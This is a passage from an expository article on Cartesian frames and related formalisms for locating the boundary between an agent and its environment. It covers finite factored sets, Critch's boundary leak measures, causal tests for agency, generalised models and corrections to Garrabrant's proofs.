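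In Garrabrant's words, the world's description must be "refined enough to play nicely with the factorization into A and E". In the failing table, a dry day may be due to the umbrella or to the sun, and the description doesn't specify which. The snack table fails for a similar reason. A person may end up with an orange because the house has only oranges or because she didn't ask for the chocolate.

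Yosef and Zoe's eight-by-four table passes, and there is a general reason. Suppose that play follows a tree and that each world records the whole course of play. A given world then comes about exactly when each player's strategy contains the moves that player makes along that path. This is one condition on the row and a separate condition on the column, so the cells form a rectangle. The converse is false. The table

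$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 & w_1 & w_2 \\ w_4 & w_5 & w_2 \\ w_4 & w_3 & w_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

divides into five rectangles, but no such tree produces it. Somebody would have to move first, and that move would sort the rows (or the columns) into groups that share no world. The first two rows share $w_2$ and the last two share $w_4$, so the rows can't be sorted this way, and $w_1$ and $w_3$ link the columns likewise. A frame can therefore meet Garrabrant's condition and still not have the order of moves that he hoped to recover from tables.

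The condition is a weak way to choose between splits. All 1,682 frames that put each of eight worlds in exactly one cell pass, because a single cell is a rectangle. Of the sixteen ways to fill a two-by-two table with "wet" and "dry", six pass. The outcome is fixed in two of these, the agent alone settles it in two, and the environment alone settles it in two. But anyone who wants to keep a failing split can make it pass by recording more detail in the worlds, if necessary until every cell has its own world. So the condition tests whether a split fits a level of description, and the describer can change either one. It also treats the two sides alike, so it doesn't help decide which is the agent.

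### Starting from factors

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant builds the structure into the set of worlds. A factorization $B$ of a set $S$ is a set of partitions, read as questions with at least two possible answers each, for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one member of $S$. Formally, if $[s]_b$ is the part of the partition $b$ that contains $s$, the function

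$$s \mapsto ([s]_b)_{b \in B}$$

from $S$ to the product of the partitions in $B$ must be one-to-one and onto. The questions in $B$ are the factors, and a finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

The four umbrella worlds have four factorizations. One is the single four-way question "Which world is it?" The others pair carrying with rain, rain with matching, and carrying with matching, where "matching" means whether the choice to carry the umbrella or not suits the weather. Eight worlds have 1,681 factorizations: one with a single eight-way question, 840 with one two-way and one four-way question, and 840 with three two-way questions. This total is one less than the number of frames above, but only by coincidence. Seven worlds have only one factorization, because seven is prime, while twelve have 13,638,241.

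Once someone has chosen a factorization, time and independence follow from it. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One question comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

The order in time depends on which variables are the factors, even though the worlds are the same. If carrying and rain are the factors, they are orthogonal, and the history of matching contains both, so both come before matching. This fits a person who decides without knowing the weather. If rain and matching are the factors, the history of carrying contains both, so carrying comes after rain. This fits a person who looks out of the window and decides only whether to dress for the weather or against it.

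### Choosing the factors from data

So far, the describer has chosen the factors. In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant calls them a "preferred basis" and a choice of what comes first. But he also thinks such a choice can be wrong. His example in the paper is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and reasons from a mistaken division of the case into variables. He wanted to start from a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities and use these to choose between factorizations.

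Suppose that it rains on a quarter of days and that, whether or not it rains, the person's umbrella matches the weather nine times out of ten:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| No umbrella | 2.5% | 67.5% |

Rain is independent of matching but not of carrying, since she carries the umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Carrying and matching are not independent either.

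Now assume that independence in the data comes from orthogonality, and write $h(R)$, $h(M)$ and $h(C)$ for the histories of rain, matching and carrying. The first two have no factor in common. The answers to any two of the three questions fix the third, so each history lies inside the union of the other two. In particular,

$$h(R) \subseteq h(C) \cup h(M).$$

Since $h(R)$ shares nothing with $h(M)$, it lies inside $h(C)$. By the same argument $h(M)$ lies inside $h(C)$, and it isn't empty, because the umbrella sometimes matches the weather and sometimes doesn't. So $h(C)$ strictly contains $h(R)$, which means that rain comes before carrying. We have inferred from the four percentages alone that she decides after the weather is settled.

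Pearl's method couldn't have done this. Applied to rain and carrying alone, it shows that they are correlated but not which comes first. If we add matching, any two of the variables determine the third, and Garrabrant points out that the method as Pearl first presents it has no tools for variables related in this way.

The inference works only if there are no coincidences. In the last section's example, a person carries the umbrella on exactly half of all days regardless of the weather, so rain is independent of both carrying and matching. If both independences came from orthogonality, the history of rain would lie inside the union of the histories of carrying and matching while sharing nothing with either. It would then be empty, which is impossible if the weather varies. At least one of the independences must therefore be an accident, and the percentages don't show which.

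*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into an alternative to causal graphs. It defines structural independence and proves that two variables have it exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The finite factored sets paper already had a theorem of this form. If rain and carrying are the factors, they are independent however often it rains and however often she carries the umbrella. Rain and matching are independent only if she carries it exactly half the time (or the weather never changes), so their independence is not structural.

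The 2024 paper also puts more weight on levels of description. It describes causal graphs as powerful when the relevant variables are known and lie at the same level of abstraction, and presents its own models as a way to handle probabilistic and deterministic relationships at every level together. One model can then include "the person gets wet" alongside carrying and rain, even though those two fully determine it.

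### What factors add to a frame

A finite frame in which both sides have at least two options amounts to a set $A \times E$ with two factors, together with a function from that set to $W$. In the interview, Garrabrant says his dissatisfaction with frames began with this product form. Writing $A \times E$ assumes that one can change the agent's option without changing the environment's. He wanted to derive that independence, which led him to orthogonality.

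If a world set has several factors, we can assign each one to the agent or to the environment. With the three digits as factors, this leaves eight of the 1,682 splits. If probabilities determined the factors, this large reduction wouldn't depend on who describes the world. But the factors give us no way to choose among the eight, or to tell which side is the agent. Garrabrant carries over the idea of a subagent by saying that a team's output screens off a member's choices from the world. Once we know what the team has sent out through its official channels, learning more about the member tells us nothing more about what happens. This relation is symmetric between the member and the world, which Filan found strange. Garrabrant told Filan that he was more confused about how to define an agent in a factored set than he had been before, and that he would rather not have to decide which partitions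 count as agents.

Using frequencies to find an agent's options is also risky, because a distribution over worlds shows only how often the agent does each thing, while a frame describes what it could do. The person at the window has four options in her frame, but the percentages above reduce her part to one two-way question, whether she matches the weather. If she were perfectly careful, only two worlds would ever occur, the umbrella in the rain and no umbrella in the sun. Because two is prime, the only factorization of those worlds consists of a single question. The data alone would then show no split between her and the weather, even though her control over the umbrella would be at its most reliable.

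Garrabrant later lost some confidence in this view. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, he writes that finite factored sets were largely about discovering "the one true underlying factorization", and that he no longer expects things to be so simple. We may need several frames at once with no single factorization underneath them. The umbrella example shows how. A factorization that contained carrying, rain and matching would need eight worlds, but there are only four, so using both the blind person's factors and the window-watcher's requires two factorizations. Garrabrant also hints at this attitude in his interview with Filan. He calls it "variable non-realism", meaning that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. If two variables are exact copies, he sees no sense in asking which of them a third depends on.

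### Organisms and leaks

Andrew Critch's 2022 posts on boundaries start from living systems. His examples of boundaries are a cell membrane, the fence around a yard and a national border. He avoids the word "agent", since many living systems are not very agentic, and doesn't assume they optimise anything.

Critch divides the state of the world at each moment $t$ into four parts that together account for everything once. $V$ is the system's interior, which he calls the viscera. $A$ is the active part of its boundary, which the interior mostly controls, and $P$ is the passive part, which the surroundings mostly control. $E$ is the environment. He then measures two kinds of leak:

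$$\mathrm{Infil} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

The expression $I(X; Y \mid Z)$ is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning $Y$ improves a prediction of $X$ for somebody who already knows $Z$. $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the values over time, for instance by averaging them. Infiltration is zero if the environment affects the system's next state only through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is zero if the interior affects the environment only through the active boundary. In real organisms, both quantities are only close to zero.

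Suppose an organism's interior is one bit that copies its passive boundary at each step, except that one time in ten it copies the environment directly. If the environment's bit is a fair coin toss independent of the boundary's, infiltration is about 0.05 bits per step. If the interior always copied the environment directly, infiltration would be one bit per step.

These measures give a reason for preferring the boundary around a bird to the one around its left wing and a passing cloud. Suppose a world has four cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step cells 1 and 2 swap their contents, and so do cells 3 and 4. The starting contents are four fair coin tosses, and no cells are set aside as a boundary. A line around cells 1 and 2 has no leak in either direction. A line around cell 1 leaks one bit each way at every step, and a line around cells 1 and 3 leaks two bits each way. Cells 1 and 3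 are like the wing and the cloud, because their next state depends entirely on cells outside the line.

Critch also requires the interior and boundary together to follow a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going. A decision rule is any function that takes the current $V$, $A$ and $P$ and gives probabilities for the next interior and active boundary. A rule fits a system over a period if it predicts the system well throughout, which requires that little leaks in and that the system doesn't wreck its own boundary. A rule can allow leaks. When two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, they cross each other's boundaries, but Critch doesn't count this as a violation if each opened up by its own decision rule.

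All this adds time, probabilities and a layer between the two sides to a frame. Critch thinks these additions give boundaries a relatively objective meaning, or at least one that different observers can verify. That seems right for the four cells once we agree that the world consists of cells. Suppose instead that we describe the same world by the contents of cells 1 and 2, whether cell 3 matches cell 1, and whether cell 4 matches cell 2. These four answers still fix the state, and they also start as four independent coin tosses. When the cells swap, the answers to the two matching questions also swap, and nothing else affects them. So a line between cells 1 and 2 on one side and the two matching questions on the other has no leak either, even though the "organism" made of matching questions is spread over all four cells. The measures rule out many splits, including the wing and the cloud,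 but they rate this split as highly as the obvious one.

They also depend on the probabilities of histories. A house with its door wide open scores as sealed if nothing outside ever varies, because an unvarying environment carries no information. Exchanging $V$ with $E$ and $A$ with $P$ turns infiltration into exfiltration, so the two measures don't show which side is the organism. The persistence condition is meant to settle this, but a rock's interior also stays apart from its surroundings and doesn't destroy its own surface. Since any function counts as a decision rule, a rock seems to qualify.

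### Objects or information

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, which is partly a reply to Critch, Garrabrant prefers factoring the world's states to sorting its objects. He accepts that sorting works well for physical things. For example, we can assign some atoms to the United States and others to Canada, though some on the border are ambiguous. Sorting works badly for a gene, a meme, an algorithm, or an organism that its environment is predicting, because none of these is a particular collection of atoms. He predicts that such "informational organisms" will become more powerful relative to physical ones, and that frames built around them will then have more predictive power. That would be a reason to favour some splits, but it depends on what is worth predicting and could change over time.

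Garrabrant and Critch disagree less than the title suggests. Critch commented that he wanted his concept to cover social boundaries too, which are hard to express in terms of particles, and Garrabrant agreed about the wording. Garrabrant also conceded that factored sets cannot express the direction in which information flows, which Critch's active and passive parts do express.

Garrabrant adapts frames to boundaries like Critch's by letting the two sides overlap. Ordinary frames are "thin", with everything on one side or the other. In a thick frame, the inside and the outside share some features, and they are independent of each other once we know the state of the shared part. If $B$ is the set of states of the shared part, and $A_f$ and $E_f$ are the inside and outside states that agree with $f$, the state space is

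$$S = \bigsqcup_{f \in B} A_f \times E_f.$$

In the example where Mia, Noor and Otto each set one binary digit, suppose the inside is Mia's and Noor's digits and the outside is Noor's and Otto's, so that Noor's digit is the boundary. Each side has four states, but in eight of the sixteen pairs the two sides have different values for Noor's digit. A Cartesian frame needs a world in every cell, so this split gives two frames with two rows and two columns, one for each value of Noor's digit, rather than a single frame with four rows and four columns.

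The overlap need not be a membrane. The thick frame is whatever screens an agent off from its environment, so Garrabrant suggests that it might include the history of the agent's development. He also restates the familiar concerns of privacy and free will in these terms. Keeping information in, which limits what Critch calls exfiltration, protects the inside's privacy. Keeping the outside from controlling the inside, which limits what Critch calls infiltration, protects its free will.

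### Would it act differently if its actions worked differently?

Factors and boundaries don't distinguish an agent from a rock, but the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Agents* (2022) is meant to. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A river would run down the same slope whatever its water did to the fields below, but a farmer irrigating those fields would stop if the water began to kill the crops.

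The test uses a causal model, in which each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes determine it. One changes a mechanism and checks whether any other mechanism changes in response. In the umbrella example, the variables are rain, carrying the umbrella and getting wet. Normally the person carries the umbrella when it rains, and she gets wet only if it rains and she doesn't have it. Suppose the umbrella starts to leak so badly that it is useless, which changes the mechanism for getting wet. Once she learns this, she stops carrying it. Her rule for carrying has changed because the effect of carrying has changed, so carrying counts as an agent's decision under the test.

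If the model includes only rain and carrying, and not getting wet, then carrying affects nothing in it. We can still change how often it rains, but a person who looks out of the window keeps the same rule however rare rain becomes, so the test does not identify an agent.

Adding a variable can also change who counts as the agent. Suppose her husband hands her the umbrella in the morning and she always takes whatever he hands her. The new variable is what he hands her. When the umbrella begins to leak, his rule changes but hers stays the same. The decision now belongs to him, though with the shorter list of variables it seemed to be hers.

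This is less damaging than it looks. In the shorter model, something that settles whether she carries the umbrella adapts to leaks. That is correct, since the couple does both. The longer model shows more exactly which part of the couple adapts. The two models conflict only if we read the shorter one as a claim about the wife alone. Jørgensen and colleagues give conditions for when a one-agent model is a valid abstraction of a two-agent model, and this is the kind of check needed to show that two such models fit together.

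This addition leaves the describer less freedom than the others considered here. Once somebody has named the variables, an experiment can test whether the husband would stop handing over a leaking umbrella, and the result depends on his purposes rather than the describer's. But the test requires information that no frame over the original worlds contains. The four umbrella worlds include no day on which she carries an umbrella in the rain and gets soaked, so the describer has to add that world and then find out what the couple would do in it.

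The describer also has to decide how much time to allow a system to adapt. A moth keeps flying to lamps all its life, even if they burn it, but over many generations moths might evolve to avoid lamps that kill them. If the model covers one evening, the moth's flight is a fixed rule and the test finds no agent. If it covers ten thousand years, the lineage adapts, and the individual moth's part is like that of the wife who takes what she is handed.

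## The view that the formalism cannot decide the question

Each proposal for favouring some splits added something to the worlds, such as factors, probabilities or causal mechanisms. One may conclude that frames by themselves have no bearing on which split is right. Someone has to choose a split before there is a frame, and the theorems about control and observation take that choice as given. Similarly, a gambler can use the axioms of probability to work out what follows from her odds, but not to decide which odds to accept. This view allows for exactly one correct split, provided that people find it by other means.

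### The atmosphere as an agent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised Garrabrant's series in his Alignment Newsletter soon after it came out. He describes frames as a way of thinking about agency and warns readers not to expect a result that tells them how to look at a neural network and find agents in it. To illustrate the definitions he uses a deliberately bad agent, the atmosphere. It "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and its environment settles whether the ice sheets melt:

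| | Ice melts | Ice doesn't melt |
|---|---|---|
| Trap sunlight | Hot | Neutral |
| Don't trap sunlight | Neutral | Cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer, and it can prevent a hot world. It controls nothing, because both rows contain "Neutral". If the worlds instead record separately whether the atmosphere traps sunlight and whether the ice melts, the atmosphere controls whether sunlight is trapped. Its table is then the same as the two-row umbrella table except for the labels. Shah says that the atmosphere shouldn't be modelled as an agent, and few people would disagree, but nobody could learn this from the table.

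A neural network raises the same problem. After training, its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) are fixed, so if it involves no randomness, it gives one output for each input. With the inputs as columns, its frame has a single row, and the network observes everything and controls nothing. Shah suggests another reading, in which the network "chooses" what to compute by choosing its weights. This frame has a row for every setting of the weights, and if these settings cover every function of the inputs, the network can observe its inputs. A third frame has one row for each possible output, whatever the input, so its agent can't observe its inputs. The network is the same in all three cases. Anyone who prefers the second frame needs a reason to treat weights the network doesn't have as options for it.

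### Options that nobody takes

Because frames take free choice as basic, Shah concludes that the theory doesn't apply directly to deterministic physical laws, under which the state of the world at one time fixes everything that happens later. If it rains and the person carries her umbrella, the other three worlds in her table never happen. A reader of Garrabrant's introductory post asked where the agent's freedom could be if prior causes completely constrain the agent.

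If $W$ contains only the history that actually happens, every cell of every table holds that history, so every frame with at least one row and one column collapses to a single cell. The person and the rest of the world then have the same frame. Nobody controls anything, and nothing distinguishes one split from another. So the question of where to draw the boundary arises only for someone who has already included histories in $W$ that don't happen.

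A determinist can include other possible histories by letting the starting state vary. The four cells from the last section, which swap their contents in pairs, have 16 possible starting states and so 16 histories. If the agent's options are the possible starting contents of cells 1 and 2, and the environment's are those of cells 3 and 4, the frame has four rows and four columns, with a different history in each entry. But the rows no longer represent choices, since nobody chooses the state she starts in.

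This frame doesn't help to locate the boundary either. If the agent is cells 1 and 3 instead, the table still has four rows, four columns and 16 different histories, and the agent still controls 2,702 of the 65,536 sets of histories. Critch's measures distinguish the two splits sharply, because only the second boundary leaks. The patterns of the two tables don't show this difference, because they leave out how the cells affect one another.

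An observation by another reader of the introductory post explains why the example is typical. Physical laws at the smallest scale need not merge different states into one, and if they never do, a table over complete physical histories has a different history in every cell. Such a table records only the two choices, and an agent with at least two options in it can't observe anything that varies between columns. To get a frame like that of the person at the window, someone has to decide which differences between histories to ignore.

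### Agency from the inside

Shah's answer to the problem about determinism is that a frame models what agency looks like "from the inside". If we treat part of the world as capable of making choices, we can use a frame to describe its perspective. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant similarly says that frames add a first-person perspective, with choices and uncertainty, to a third-person set of possible worlds. He imagines the real world as an enormous static object, and someone who zooms in on part of it may see something that looks like a function, with several possible inputs and a definite result for each. He wants to treat agency as a special case of this, and he allows that the way one groups things may affect which parts look like functions.

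The inside perspective need not be an illusion. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a deterministic chooser that uses a non-deterministic theory to generate its alternatives. A chess program, for example, can list its legal moves, work out the consequences of each, and play the best one. It may always play the same move in the same position, but it finds that move by comparing it with others. The moves it never plays are still part of its computation and can be rows of a frame.

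One possible reason to favour some splits over others is that the chess program contains a list of options, and the atmosphere presumably does not. The program has this list whoever describes it, but we can learn that only by examining how the program works, not from the frame. The list also leaves part of the boundary open. A list that includes "knight to f3" doesn't settle whether the robot arm that moves the knight belongs to the agent.

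An agent may also be wrong about its options. Before the driver hears of the countryside road, her table has two rows, while someone who knows the area would give her three. If a frame describes her perspective, the two-row table is right. It is less clear which table is right if the frame describes what she could do, because she could drive down the third road but has no reason to consider it.

### Adding probabilities

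Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over environment options among the things the theory still needs. With one, they could express the claim that an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. We can attach such a measure to the columns of any frame, so adding it doesn't by itself favour one split over another. But it does let us get a testable claim from a frame, if we also assume that the chances of the columns are the same whichever row the agent picks.

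Suppose it rains on 25% of days, and each morning the person tosses a coin to decide whether to carry her umbrella. It rains equally often whether or not she carries it, so the frame in which she settles whether to carry it and the environment settles whether it rains passes the test. But her choice suits the weather on 25% of the days when she carries the umbrella and 75% of the days when she leaves it, so the frame in which the environment instead settles whether her choice suits the weather fails.

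She can also look out of the window and let the coin decide whether to match the weather. It still rains on a quarter of days whichever way the coin lands, so the frame in which she settles matching and the environment settles rain passes. If the environment settles carrying instead, the frame fails, because she carries the umbrella on 25% of matching days and 75% of the others. Two of the four splits pass, and both leave the weather to the environment. So probabilities combined with experiments could rule out some splits but couldn't decide between these two, and someone has to choose what the coin should determine before the experiment can begin.

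### Adding goals

Garrabrant and colleagues expect utility to be easier to add than probability. Their snack example already has levels of enjoyment, which are close to utilities. In the introductory post, Garrabrant turns a frame into an ordinary game table by giving each side a utility function, though he finds it a bit odd for an environment to have one. Giving only one side a utility function would mark it as the agent, much as the reward does in Hutter's model. It wouldn't show that the boundary is in the right place, because one can apply the same utility function on worlds to every frame over $W$.

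Knowing a system's actual goal might help more, because we could then look for a boundary that makes the system's behaviour a good way of pursuing that goal. But we would need an independent way of finding the goal, since a goal that treats all outcomes as equally good fits any behaviour and any boundary.

A reader of Garrabrant's last post suggested using frames to distinguish goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs. For example, someone who wants only to be happy would accept a drug that makes her happy, but someone who wants her children to be safe wouldn't accept a drug that makes her believe they are. The reader thought this distinction depends on where the boundary lies. If so, we need a boundary before we can say which kind of goal someone has.

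### Adding logical uncertainty

A person can be unsure of something that follows from what she already knows, such as whether 8,633 is prime. This is called logical uncertainty, and Garrabrant describes connecting it with frames as a major open problem. The difficulty is that a frame assumes a set of possible worlds, including some that don't happen.

If the machine that Garrabrant asks about prime numbers is always asked about 8,633, its table has one column in which the number is prime and one in which it isn't. But 8,633 is 89 times 97, so no possible world belongs in the first column. If we remove that column, the machine can guarantee a correct answer by saying "not prime" without doing any arithmetic. The frame therefore gives the machine control over whether its answer is correct, though it may not know which answer is correct. If we keep the column to represent the machine's ignorance,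 we have to include worlds that contradict arithmetic.

A theory of logical uncertainty might also help with options that nobody takes. An agent that follows fixed rules is unsure of the result of its calculation while it deliberates. We could count every act it hasn't yet ruled out as an option, which would give the rows a meaning even in a deterministic world. But the rows would depend on who was doing the reasoning, because someone who could simulate the agent quickly would see only one row where the agent sees several. So we might use such a theory to decide which options to include for each reasoner, but it probably wouldn't identify a single split that is correct for everyone.

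Some of the open problems are about the calculus itself. For example, Garrabrant asks whether deciding if there is a morphism between two frames is NP-complete, which would mean that a fast general method probably doesn't exist. An answer would matter to anyone who wanted a computer to compare frames, but it wouldn't help us choose which frame to start with.

### Generalised models

In a 2021 post, *Cartesian frames as generalised models*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, showed how to see frames as examples of a broader kind of model. A generalised model describes the world through a list of features, such as the temperature of a room, each with a range of possible values. It also specifies which combinations of values can occur and assigns probabilities to some of them.

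The two-row umbrella frame, for example, can be described with three features: the person's option, the environment's option and the resulting world. The first two have two values each and the third has four, which gives 16 combinations, but the model allows only the four that agree with the table. This description includes the split between person and environment as its first two features. Removing them leaves four worlds and no record of who settles what.

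Generalised models have named features and probabilities, which frames lack. Probabilities can rule out some splits, as the coin test shows. Named features make some divisions look more natural than others, because one can assign whole features to the agent or the environment. Factors play the same role in a finite factored set, and the same doubt applies here, since the modeller chooses the features.

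### Corrections to the proofs

The question of what frames can decide depends partly on whether the theorems are true. Readers found several errors, most of which were easy to fix. One of the clearest concerned the sum of two frames, in which the agent chooses between the options of two agents. Garrabrant originally claimed that, apart from degenerate cases, the sum's agent controls exactly the sets that at least one of the two original agents controls. Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two worlds, $x$ and $y$:

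$$C = \begin{pmatrix} y & x \\ x & x \end{pmatrix} \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} x & y \\ y & y \end{pmatrix}$$

Think of $x$ as a light being on and $y$ as its being off. The agent of $C$ can guarantee that the light is on but can't guarantee that it is off, and the agent of $D$ is in the opposite position. So neither controls the light. In the sum, the agent can pick the second row of $C$ or the second row of $D$:

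$$C \oplus D = \begin{pmatrix} y & y & x & x \\ x & x & x & x \\ x & y & x & y \\ y & y & y & y \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row keeps the light on and the fourth keeps it off, so this agent does control the light. A supervisor who decides which of two people acts can therefore control something that neither person controls.

Garrabrant deleted the claim, whose proof he had called trivial. The corresponding claim about ensurable sets is correct, with an exception, because a single row ensures a set and each row of the sum comes from one of the two agents. The exception arises if $C$ is a single cell and $D$ has no rows or columns. Their sum then has one row and no columns, so its agent vacuously ensures every set, although neither original agent does. In a product, where the environment chooses between the two situations, the agent does control exactly the sets that both original agents control.

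The proofs that the eight definitions of observation are equivalent also needed repairs. One step treated two columns with the same entries as the same column, which is valid only after merging duplicates. Another relied on splitting an assumption into two parts. For the person at the window, assuming "rain or sun" leaves her four options. Assuming rain and sun separately and then taking the product gives her $4 \times 4 = 16$ options, most of them duplicates. The two frames are equivalent but not isomorphic, so the proof needed another argument, which one reader worked out with Shah's help. Readers also found that some of the definitions disagree when the agent has no options, so the multiplicative definitions needed an exception for that case.

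Kumar was translating the results into higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. His version required the frames over a world set to form a set, but there are too many frames for that if the agent's options can be any set. He asked whether much would be lost by considering only finite frames, and Garrabrant replied that he had mostly imagined finite cases anyway. Another reader encoded the basic definition in a different theorem prover, Avalog, and described the result as still very basic.

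None of these corrections affects the theorem that nothing is both controllable and observable, which has its own short proof. Much of the trouble came from frames with no rows or no columns, although these seem like technicalities.

### Use since 2020

Shah welcomed frames as a formal way to compare different boundaries around an agent, which AI safety researchers had long discussed without a good formalisation. He could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems without reading the proofs, which he takes as a sign that a theory may be useful. The general definition of a subagent was an exception, and he left it out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive. Another reader, reviewing the introductory post, said it had changed how he thought about his own life by connecting how much agency he has with which facts he can force to be true.

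Garrabrant had hoped that a decent-sized group on the forum would come to use frames as readily as the cybernetic agent model, but there is little sign that this happened. As a rough measure, other posts and comments on the forum linked to his introductory post 19 times in 2021, nine times in 2022, four times each in 2023 and 2024, and once in 2025. Some of the early links concern Garrabrant's own move to finite factored sets, and others come from Critch's work on boundaries. The count excludes academic papers, at least one of which, the 2024 paper on informal safety guarantees, builds directly on controllable sets.

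Much of the newer research on the same questions uses other tools, such as the causal models of Jørgensen and colleagues and the AIXI variants that Wyeth and Hutter study.
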